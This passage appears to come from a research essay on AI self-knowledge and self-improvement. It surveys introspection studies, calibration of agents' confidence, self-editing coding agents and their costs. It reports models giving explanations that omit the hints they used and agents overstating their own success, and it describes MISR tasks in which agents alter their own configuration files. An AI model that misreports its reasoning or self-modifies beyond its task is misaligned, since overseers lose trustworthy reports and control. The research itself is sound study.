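where Q(h, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. It optimises only the present choice. A transcriber that planned like AIXI would work out the best order for all the remaining boxes before opening one. If it planned like Self-AIXI, it would ask only which box to open now, given how it usually goes on. Its usual behaviour may be poor at first, but each choice is at least as good as what the self-model predicted, and the self-model then learns from that choice.

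Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof has three main steps:

1. The self-model becomes accurate, because the agent's actual policy is one of its hypotheses.
2. Once the agent does what the self-model predicts, choosing the best single action hardly improves on the predicted behaviour.
3. If an agent can gain little by changing any single action, its whole policy is close to optimal.

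Step 3 needs a further condition, which limits how much larger the agent's shortfall may be after an unusual action than after its normal ones. If α is that limit and the possible gain at each step is below β, the total shortfall is below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ at 0.99, α at 0 and β at 0.001, the shortfall is below 0.1. Raising α to 0.005 roughly doubles that bound, and from about 0.01 there is no bound. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition but don't prove it. Step 1 also requires the set of policies to include Self-AIXI's own, and they leave open which interesting sets do. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI is incomputable when it considers every possible environment, and the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes to catch up.

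They also tested a computable approximation. Two agents each ran 500 simulations of the future before every move. The first chose its actions in these simulations at random, and the second chose them with a learned model of its own behaviour. Each agent played five small games once, for 10,000 steps. Their average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps were:

| Game | Without a self-model | With a self-model |
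| --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the first two games, which were among the easier ones. In the other three, the agent without a self-model can also reach optimal play, but it needs more data and computation. The transcriber would learn little about which box to open by simulating a future in which it abandons pages at random, and a self-model lets it avoid such simulations. But random choice is a weak baseline, and with one run per game, the size of the gain is uncertain.

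### What language models detect in themselves

The agents in these games learned their self-models from their own actions. An agent built on a language model seems to have an even easier source, because it can prompt the model to describe itself. This takes seconds, but the description might be made up.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether such answers depend on the internal states they describe. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the activations of the company's Claude models when he asked them to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting list of numbers represents the word's concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought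 into its network, added these numbers to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. Without the requirement on order, a model could have succeeded by noticing an odd word in its own answer and inferring that the concept had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, no publicly released model in the study claimed a detection in 100 trials.

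Injection didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that it didn't just make the model more inclined to agree with anything. Lindsey also tested whether the model might be claiming detections only as a way to bring up the injected concept. He told it that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%. Much of the effect depended on the warning about injected thoughts. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

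At these rates, an agent would learn very little from a "no". Suppose the transcriber thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with its activations. If it detects tampering a fifth of the time, a "no" lowers that chance only to about 8%. A "yes" would be much stronger evidence, but the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3% even with no false alarms in 100 trials. At that rate, a "yes" would raise the chance of tampering to 43%.

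Lindsey also tested a less artificial use of introspection. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word, it more often said the word was intentional. The model was therefore judging its intentions partly from its earlier internal state, not only from the text. If this ability became reliable enough, an agent could use it to check whether someone had altered its notes.

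In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) have since repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 75% of the time. If Qwen could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something unusual has happened but don't reliably identify what it is.

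Their controls were stricter than Lindsey's. They asked the models whether someone had injected a thought into another model, and at many layers "yes" was as common as when they asked about the model itself. Detections at those layers may only reflect a bias produced by that kind of question. Even at one of the best layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time under a strong injection. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so some of the detection is probably real, but the raw rates overstate it.

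*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how the detection works. In the model Gemma3-27B, one group of internal features responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses a later group that otherwise produces the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The researchers found no ability to detect injected concepts in the model before it was trained for conversation. That version claimed detections in about 40% of trials whether or not they had injected anything. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared when its developers trained it to prefer some answers over others.

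Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7%. Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in trials where the models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but later layers suppressed them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) measured how well such hidden probabilities distinguish nine concepts and found up to 1.66 bits of information, out of the roughly 3.17 needed for perfect identification. That seems to conflict with the view that models don't recognise what was injected, but Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes its concept a likelier word even if the model hasn't recognised it. An agent that can read its model's probabilities could therefore learn more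 from them than from the model's answers, at least about whether something was wrong.

### The small part that a model can report

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies which internal states a model can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the activation pattern that most directly makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They use the name "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these patterns.

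In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was strong, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". To test whether the J-space has a special role, they recorded the model's representations of various concepts, much as Lindsey had, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Yet swapping the inside parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts at the same strength. Even the 5% effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

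Models therefore seem unable to report most of what they compute. When the researchers asked a model for the next word of a text that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the label "adjective" didn't appear in its J-space. The label appeared when they asked which part of speech would come next. The model had used the grammatical category both times, but could report it only when the question was about the category. The transcriber might similarly be able to report that it is thinking about a date, but not what made it read a 7 as a 1. Gurnee and colleagues caution that their method captures the reportable part only approximately and misses many concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express.

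### Whether a model knows more than an observer

The injection studies show that some internal information can reach a report, but models' answers to ordinary questions about themselves may still not use it. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested this on 21 models with public weights in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked the models which sentences were grammatical or which words were likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. Any competent model would call most of the same sentences grammatical, so a match alone doesn't show introspection. They therefore measured whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted the probabilities of another model with nearly identical knowledge, and found that they did not.

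In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and the models did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. The advantage didn't extend to long answers, or to predicting when a user's hints would sway them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison and found no such advantage. It trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how each would respond if a prompt changed. Training made both much better at predicting their own behaviour, but each model was equally good at predicting the other's.

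*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' answers about themselves with the measured behaviour of many models. The answers scored +0.27 for fit with the model that gave them and +0.25 for fit with other models. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than the model's own answers did (+0.24). The answers evidently contain a good deal of information about how language models behave in general, but very little about how they differ from one another.

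These results are compatible with Lindsey's. His injected concepts left no trace in the conversation, so a model could detect them only from its internal state. In Song and colleagues' test, a model could answer well from general knowledge of grammar, and to do better than a nearly identical model it had to report small peculiarities of its own. Those peculiarities may never reach the part of its activations that it can report on. The studies also used different models. Lindsey's best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, while Song and colleagues tested open models, some of them much smaller. So models can probably report a few of their internal states, though unreliably, and probably seldom use this ability when general knowledge supplies an answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

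Privileged access matters less to an agent than to a philosopher. If the transcriber can predict which pages it will misread, the prediction is useful even if another model could make it. The computation required does matter, though. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, proposed by Song and colleagues in a second paper, under which a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same computation or less. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examined, a simple statistical formula applied to the model's input did as well as the model's own report. An agent that could use such a formula would gain nothing by asking its model to introspect.

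### Predicting success at a task

Self-knowledge is most directly useful when an agent has to decide whether to attempt a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. All the models overestimated their success rate. Most still did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they solved than to the ones they failed. Newer and larger models were no better at this, except in the Claude family.

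The second experiment measured how much money these estimates were worth. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in turn. The model earned $1 for each contract it accepted and fulfilled, lost $1 for each it accepted and failed, and got nothing for those it declined. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil half of them, so always accepting would earn nothing on average, as would always declining. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would accept only that half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. By the formula for the value of information, perfect knowledge of its own abilities is therefore worth 50 cents a contract here.

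No model learned to predict that accurately which tasks it could do, although each saw the results of its earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, even though its predictions had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made roughly no profit.

An agent can earn more by dropping the contracts it is least sure of. Suppose it can fulfil 50 of 100 contracts, and it earns $1 for each accepted contract it fulfils and loses $1 for each it fails. If it accepts 90 and fulfils 47, it makes $4. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and fulfils 32, it makes $14. It ranks the contracts the same way in both cases, and has only learned that it fails more often than it thought.

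Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. The models lost money mainly because they misjudged their abilities, so better self-knowledge would have improved their choices. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances.

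The third experiment allowed reasoning. Ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chances of success after every action. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

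Two newer studies find similar weaknesses. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged their own work after finishing it. An agent based on Google's Gemini estimated its success rate at 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. Agents' estimates were generally most accurate when they were asked to look for bugs in their work, but they were still overconfident.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates two things that an agent's confidence might reflect: how hard the task is and how the current attempt is going. It tested small Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It scored confidence by the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Early in an attempt, the untrained agents' confidence scored about 0.83 at distinguishing tasks they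 would complete from tasks they wouldn't. Across different attempts at the same task, confidence over all steps scored only about 0.65. A rule that used no information about the agent and simply lowered the predicted chance of success with every step did better. An agent like this would learn more about whether to give up from a step counter than from its own confidence.

### Correcting self-reports with a record

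An agent can correct much of its overconfidence with simple arithmetic. Suppose the transcriber rates its confidence on 300 pages before transcribing them, then compares its work with correct transcriptions. If only 60% of the pages it rated at 90% were right, it should treat "90%" as 60% from then on. The whole process takes less than half an hour. The agent's scaffold should probably apply the correction, because the models in Barkan and colleagues' second experiment remained overconfident even with their failures in context.

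The correction makes the transcriber's confidence right on average, but it doesn't improve how the transcriber ranks pages by their chance of error. If it is equally confident about two pages and will misread one of them, adjusting its confidence won't reveal which one. Its accuracy on typed forms is also weak evidence of its accuracy on handwritten letters. Within those limits, the self-knowledge an agent can get fairly reliably and with little effort today is its average speed, its success rate on familiar kinds of task, and a rough ranking of tasks by difficulty.

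Explanations are just as easy to ask for and much less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the right answer in a series of multiple-choice examples always came first. Models picked up the pattern and chose the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons. In another experiment, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. If the transcriber asks its model why it misread a date, the transcriber should treat the reply as a guess to test on other dates.

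The transcriber would need interpretability methods to find out how its weights produced the error, and these are still slow and incomplete. Using its confidence to predict whether the current attempt will fail takes little effort, but the prediction is poor. It could instead transcribe the same page several times and compare the results, but that would leave less time for other pages, and it might make the same mistake every time.

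## What agents have gained by rewriting their own code

The transcriber may not be able to find out why its weights misread a date, but its scaffold is ordinary software, which language models have become good at working on. Since 2025, several groups have built systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents repeatedly edit their own scaffolds and each result is tested before being kept or discarded. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes such self-editing from ordinary programming by how long the effects last. An agent that fixes a bug in a user's program has improved one solution, but if it gives itself a better tool for finding bugs, it will also handle later tasks differently.

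Nearly all of these agents are coding agents, which write and repair software. They are convenient to study because an agent that gets better at editing programs should also get better at editing itself. Researchers usually test them on Polyglot or on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. SWE-bench Verified has since proved flawed, so its scores are useful only for comparing agents within the same study.

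### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed, and describes one general improvement in the form of a bug report.
3. The parent edits its own code to make this improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets more tasks, usually 50.
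5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In step 1, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. By the time it has nine working children, its weight has fallen to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. So the system prefers good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

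Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, creating one new agent in each. About half of the new agents could still edit code. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best descendant solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so agents that still worked would have cost over $14,000. Most of the money therefore probably went to testing edits rather than generating them.

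The edits were fairly simple. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, and its descendants gained tools for viewing specific lines and replacing specific pieces of text. Some descendants made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. A programmer who read the scaffold could have suggested these improvements, as with the repair of the transcriber's dictionary fault. Zhang and colleagues started with a very basic agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. An agent that engineers had already spent months tuning would probably gain less.

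The Polyglot run also shows that the scores used to choose an agent can overstate how good it is. On the 50 tasks used to compare agents, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. A system that picks the best of many agents on a small test will tend to pick one that was lucky on that test. If the transcriber tries 80 edits on the same 50 pages, the winner will probably do somewhat worse on the rest of the archive.

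Some of the gains remained when the model changed. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot beat the starting scaffold by only about one percentage point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but a one-point difference is weak evidence.

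These agents also did less self-investigation than the design suggests. Each agent is meant to analyse its own logs, but in the experiments a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed them and passed its suggestion to the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they could use, and they see no fundamental obstacle to agents doing this step themselves. They also gave o1 a summary of the agent's design, including where its prompts and tools were and a note that the agent already picked the right common tools without being forced to. People had therefore supplied part of the self-model, and the $22,000 doesn't include their time.

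### Choosing which version to build on

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that does its own diagnosis. In each round, the best version so far looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, then chooses and implements an improvement. Half of the rating used to pick the best version comes from its benchmark score, a quarter from low cost per problem, and a quarter from speed.

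The agent's fifteen rounds of rewriting its own code cost about $7,000. It soon wrote itself better file-editing tools, and in round 9 it added a tool for finding where a name is defined in a program. Its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in round 14 and was 51% at the end. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12 to 14. On 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so a small difference between two versions is weak evidence of which is better.

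The same method hardly helped with competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The starting system averaged 76% on the two tests, although one of the models inside it, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% by itself. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids the agent added sometimes interrupted o3-mini when it would have reasoned better without them. If they are right, the agent would have gained more from learning what its model could already do than from adding new features.

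Both systems assume that a version with a high score is a good one to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong, because a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants while a lower-scoring one starts a line that keeps improving. Their system rates an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants:

rating = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks attempted by the agent and its descendants.

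Suppose agent X solved 25 of 50 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 100, while agent Y solved 20 of 50 and its descendants solved 70 of 100. X scored higher itself, but with descendants included, its rating is 37% and Y's is 60%, so the system will build on Y more often.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a fixed batch of tests on every new agent that works, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after each test whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It can therefore stop testing an agent that fails its first few tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 50.0% and 53.3% for the two earlier systems, and it used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. One of the earlier systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, ran into repeated errors after 45% of its budget, so the comparison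 with it is less informative.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each agent's line of descendants would become. But they assume that the Gödel machine's proofs use none of its budget and that only the final agent's performance counts. The transcriber completes fewer pages for every hour it spends searching. Their method could help it use 50 hours of search well, but couldn't help it decide whether to search for 50 hours or five.

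### Diagnosis or trial and error

An agent might improve because it has understood a fault in itself, or because it has tried many edits and kept the ones that worked. To separate these explanations, researchers would need ablations, which are runs with one part of the system removed. Zhang and colleagues report three:

| How the system ran | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
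| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent makes every edit, the agents still improve, but their improvements don't help with later edits. The SWE-bench score then rises by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. So self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better edits, accounts for roughly a third of the full system's gain.

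When the system can build only on its latest working agent, it gains 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It still diagnoses its failures in every round, but it can't go back after a bad edit. Its diagnoses evidently aren't reliable enough to act on without a way to undo the results. All three ablations keep the diagnosis step, however, so they can't measure how much it contributes. None of these comparisons includes a direct test, which would give another agent the same number of trials but have it propose edits without seeing its code or its failures.

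*Mendel Gödel Machine* comes closer by changing what the agent sees before it edits its code. Earlier systems usually showed it one failed attempt at one task. This system sometimes shows it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt and another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose the transcriber has spoiled a page that passed through ten of its routines, one of which is faulty. If it picks one at random to repair, it has a 10% chance of being right. If a second spoiled page passed through only three of those ten, and the same fault spoiled both pages, the chance rises to 33%. The second page was already in its records, so it needs no further tests to improve its odds.

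The Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each had 200 test runs and made 24 edits, using the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a similar number of tokens per step. On a subset of Polyglot, both started at 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, both started at 68.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%.

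This is good evidence that better diagnosis makes each trial more productive, but the newer system also favours test tasks that some agent has already failed, which could account for part of its advantage. Without comparisons between an agent's own attempts, it scored 79.7% on Polyglot, and without comparisons between agents it scored 74.6%. Both results are close to the older system's 77.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from using the two kinds of comparison together. An agent can also benefit from comparisons with other agents without learning much about itself, because it may simply copy what another agent did. The researchers could do only a few repeated runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

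In their experiments, a scaffold evolved around one model also helped another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45% of the SWE-bench subset with the starting scaffold and 75% with the one evolved around the Qwen model. An agent can therefore keep some of the benefit of studying its scaffold when someone replaces its weights. Transfer between kinds of task is less certain. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the starting scaffold scored 16.7%, the one that the Mendel Gödel Machine had evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scored 13.3%.

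In Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, the agent does without performance tests altogether. Their system, ELITE, works in four steps:

1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of its earlier edits, and proposes several improvements. Each proposal names a specific limitation in the code.
2. It implements each proposal separately, starting from the same version of itself. Scripts discard any result that doesn't run or has lost a necessary part.
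3. A language model compares the remaining versions. It looks for changes that work well together, duplicate each other, conflict, are incomplete, or are too complicated, and then writes a new version that combines the compatible ones.
4. If the new version passes stricter checks that it runs properly, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE. By reading and comparing code, ELITE thus achieved over 90% of the gain that the other systems made with the help of performance tests. It still relies on some trial and error, since its performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks for versions that don't work. But checking whether a program runs takes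 far less effort than measuring how many tasks it solves.

ELITE's agent may have succeeded without understanding itself well. Its language model may have learned during training what good coding agents contain and added the missing parts as it would to anyone else's program. This makes little difference for the agent's purposes. The transcriber doesn't have to discover everything about its program if it already knows that programs shouldn't reload a dictionary for every page. But all of these systems kept their models' weights fixed, and general knowledge of software would help much less with the weights.

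### Whether agents examine themselves unprompted

None of these systems lets the agent decide whether to examine itself. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) came closer to testing what an agent would do given the choice. It gave agents tasks that were much easier to complete if they first investigated their own situation. In one, the agent had to solve a long series of arithmetic problems in limited time, and each of its replies took a long simulated time. It could start immediately, or first look around the computer it was running on, find a configuration file, and make itself faster. In another, the file limited the agent to too few messages to finish the task. In the hardest versions, a careless change to the file would shut the agent down, and the agent could learn the rules for safe changes only by reading another file.

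Some of the tasks tested how agents look for knowledge in general. In one kind, the agent had to search the computer for answers to specific questions. In the other, it explored freely, knowing the questions would come afterwards, so it had to judge what was worth learning.

Fronsdal and Lindner also tested whether agents could do the arithmetic without the obstacle and change the file when explicitly told how, to separate self-reasoning from general ability. An agent that could do both but failed the full task had probably not realised that it should change the file. Only the most capable models of 2024 showed much self-reasoning, and it depended heavily on the situation. Performance fell as the hints became less direct, and no model passed the hardest versions.

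Even these results probably overstate how readily the agents would have examined themselves, because the researchers used the system prompt that best encouraged self-reasoning. Carefully written prompts improved performance by 5% to 20%, depending on the task. The models are now two years old, and newer ones would very likely do better, but finding a configuration file when encouraged to doesn't show that an agent would habitually look for one.

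Instructions also affect what an agent does once it has started to improve code. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested this with Claude Opus 5 on six tasks, such as packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048. The agent repeatedly improved a program for solving the task, while its own scaffold stayed fixed. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour, and only the files the agent saved carried over between sessions. The agent was given a short statement of values to guide its choice of the next change. With "openness" values, for instance, it was supposed to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones, while "conservation" values gave the opposite kind of guidance. Liang and colleagues did ten runs per task for each set of values.

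Over all six tasks, openness runs scored higher than runs with no stated values, and conservation runs scored lower. A randomly chosen openness run has about a 79% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen conservation run (counting ties as half). On one task, a programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. Irrelevant text of similar length made no detectable difference, so the content of the values statement seems to matter. Final scores also correlated more closely with the size and complexity of the agent's program than with the number of tests it ran, the money it spent, or the time it took.

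These agents could make bold changes relatively safely because they could keep a working version and go back to it. Bold changes might be a worse policy for an agent that edits its only copy of itself. The agents were also poor judges of which values would help them. When Liang and colleagues let them revise their own values, the best-performing runs got worse and the worst-performing runs improved.

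### Improving the code that trains AI systems

An AI system can also improve code outside itself that its successors depend on. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to score them. Novikov and colleagues (2025), who built it, report that AlphaEvolve made a routine for multiplying matrices 23% faster on average. Google uses that routine to train Gemini, and the change cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

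The code that AlphaEvolve improved here belonged to Google's training system, which uses so much computation that even a 1% saving can be worth a great deal. As Robeyns and colleagues point out, such results may speed up the training of the model that AlphaEvolve runs on. This creates a feedback loop, but each cycle requires a full round of training to produce a new model. AlphaEvolve also needed no self-knowledge to make the improvement. It needed to know how fast the routine ran on Google's chips, which it could measure by timing it.

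People had decided that this routine was worth improving and had supplied the test for it. The AI researcher Zitong Yang has remarked that humans still choose which code to improve. In the break-even rule's terms, they find the part of the work where f is large, and the AI system then tries to increase s. If people have to do this for every new target, the system can't speed up the time they spend on it. Laboratories may therefore see large gains on particular pieces of code but much smaller gains overall. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of research.

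### When a self-improvement run pays for itself

The figures Robeyns and colleagues published let us apply the break-even rule to their run, using dollars instead of hours. The run cost about $7,000. Across its four coding benchmarks, the average cost per attempted problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and the average score, with the benchmarks weighted equally, rose from about 50% to 63%. If we treat the scores as success rates, each solved problem cost $3.84 before the run and $2.69 after it, so the improved agent solved about 1.43 times as many problems for the same money.

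That makes g equal to 0.43 and the break-even share 0.43/1.43, or 30%. The $7,000 is 30% of about $23,300, so someone with more than that to spend on similar problems would have gained by paying for the run first. The remaining $16,300 would cover about 9,600 attempts. Someone with fewer problems than that would have done better with the starting agent.

This calculation uses the results of the run, which nobody knew beforehand. Someone deciding whether to begin would have had to allow for the chance that it would fail:

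| What the buyer values | Chance that the run succeeds | Gain if it succeeds | Break-even share | Total budget needed to repay $7,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved problems | certain | 1.43 times as many per dollar | 30% | $23,300 |
| Solved problems | 50% | 1.43 times as many per dollar | 17.6% | $39,700 |
| Solved problems | 10% | 1.43 times as many per dollar | 4.1% | $170,400 |
| Cheaper attempts only | certain | 1.12 times as many per dollar | 11% | $63,700 |

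The last row applies to a buyer whose problems the starting agent can already solve every time. That buyer saves only 21 cents per attempt and would need over 33,000 attempts to recover the $7,000.

The measured gain is uncertain. With the scores and costs from round 13 instead of round 15, the agent would have done only 1.24 times as much per dollar, and the necessary budget would have been about $36,500. The $7,000 also covers only the use of the models, not the work of the people who built the starting agent and the benchmarks, although others can now reuse what they built.

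A similar calculation for the Darwin Gödel Machine requires knowing how much its best agent costs to run. Zhang and colleagues note that their better agents generally cost more to run, but they don't give a figure for this one. If it cost the same per task as the starting agent, solving 50% of tasks instead of 20% would mean solving 2.5 times as many per dollar, and the $22,000 search would pay for itself once total spending, including the search, reached about $36,700. If it cost twice as much per task, that total would be $110,000. At 2.5 times the cost, it would solve no more problems per dollar than the starting agent, so the search would never pay for itself. The best agent would then be worth running only on problems the starting agent couldn't solve.

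The cost of the search can be spread across copies of the improved agent. A hundred copies of Robeyns and colleagues' final agent would break even after about 96 attempts each, if they all worked on similar problems. A single user with 50 bugs to fix would spend about $95 running the starting agent on them, so a $7,000 search could not pay for itself on those bugs alone.

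## Finding out what one's own goals are

In all of these experiments, people supplied the score that counted as improvement. An agent that improves itself for its own purposes needs its own standard, so it has to know its goals, and it may not. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of their grammar, and the transcriber may likewise be unable to state what counts as a finished page. Stating the goal would change nothing as long as the transcriber keeps running the same program, because the program already applies the goal.

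### When an agent needs an explicit goal

This changes when the transcriber writes a faster successor from scratch, because it has to decide what the new program should do with a page that is one-third illegible. It could copy the part of its own code that deals with such pages, and so pass the goal on without understanding it. But that works only if it can separate this part from the rest and the new program represents pages in the same way.

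An agent that plans to rely on its future self also needs to know its own goals. According to Omohundro, designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. He argues that a system that can foresee the effects of its actions will realise that its later versions will also want to modify themselves, so it should make its present goals explicit if those changes are to serve them. He gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. He therefore expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals, including how to weigh goals that conflict, such as playing chess and playing checkers.

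How much effort an agent should put into clarifying its goals depends on the decision at hand, as with any other information. Suppose 50,000 of the pages in the archive are damaged, and the transcriber doesn't know whether pages with guessed words count towards its goal. A successor that marks gaps will contribute 40,000 pages either way, because marking takes longer than guessing. A successor that guesses will contribute 50,000 if guessed pages count and none if they don't. With even odds, the transcriber should tell its successor to mark gaps. If it could first find out what its goal is, it would expect 45,000 pages instead of 40,000, so the answer is worth 5,000 pages, or five hours of work. This calculation is easy because pages measure the result in both cases, whereas an agent that doesn't know how to weigh chess against checkers has no such common unit.

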